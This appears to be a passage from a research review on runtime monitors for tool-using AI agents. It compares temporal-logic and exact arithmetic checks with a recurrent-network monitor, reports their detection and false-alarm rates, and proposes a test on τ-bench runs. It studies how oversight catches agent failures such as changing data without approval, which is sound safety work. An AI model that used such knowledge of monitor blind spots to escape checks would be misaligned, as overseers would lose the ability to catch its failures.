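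None of these studies ran a temporal-logic monitor and a recurrent network on the same rule. Dubey comes closest, comparing the random recurrent network with two fixed checks on the same runs. One check uses the results returned by the agent's tools to recalculate the total the agent reports. The other confirms that the agent made every call the task requires, which LTLf could express as "eventually A, and eventually B". The first check alone caught 60 percent of failures and the two together caught 96 percent, with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The recurrent monitor caught 54 percent and raised 11 false alarms.

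Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in those runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93 percent of failures, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. This is good evidence that an exact check is better when someone can specify the failure in advance. It is weaker evidence about temporal logic, because most of the checking was arithmetic and the recurrent monitor had never received labels for those failures.

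The recorded τ-bench runs would allow a more direct test. Approvals in these runs appear in conversation, not as tool calls, so an automaton for "no change to the data without approval" has no proposition for approval. Researchers could label the approvals by hand, then train one GRU to recognise them for the automaton and another to predict the verdict directly. Scoring both monitors on the same runs would show whether the formula still helps when the monitor has to learn what counts as an approval.
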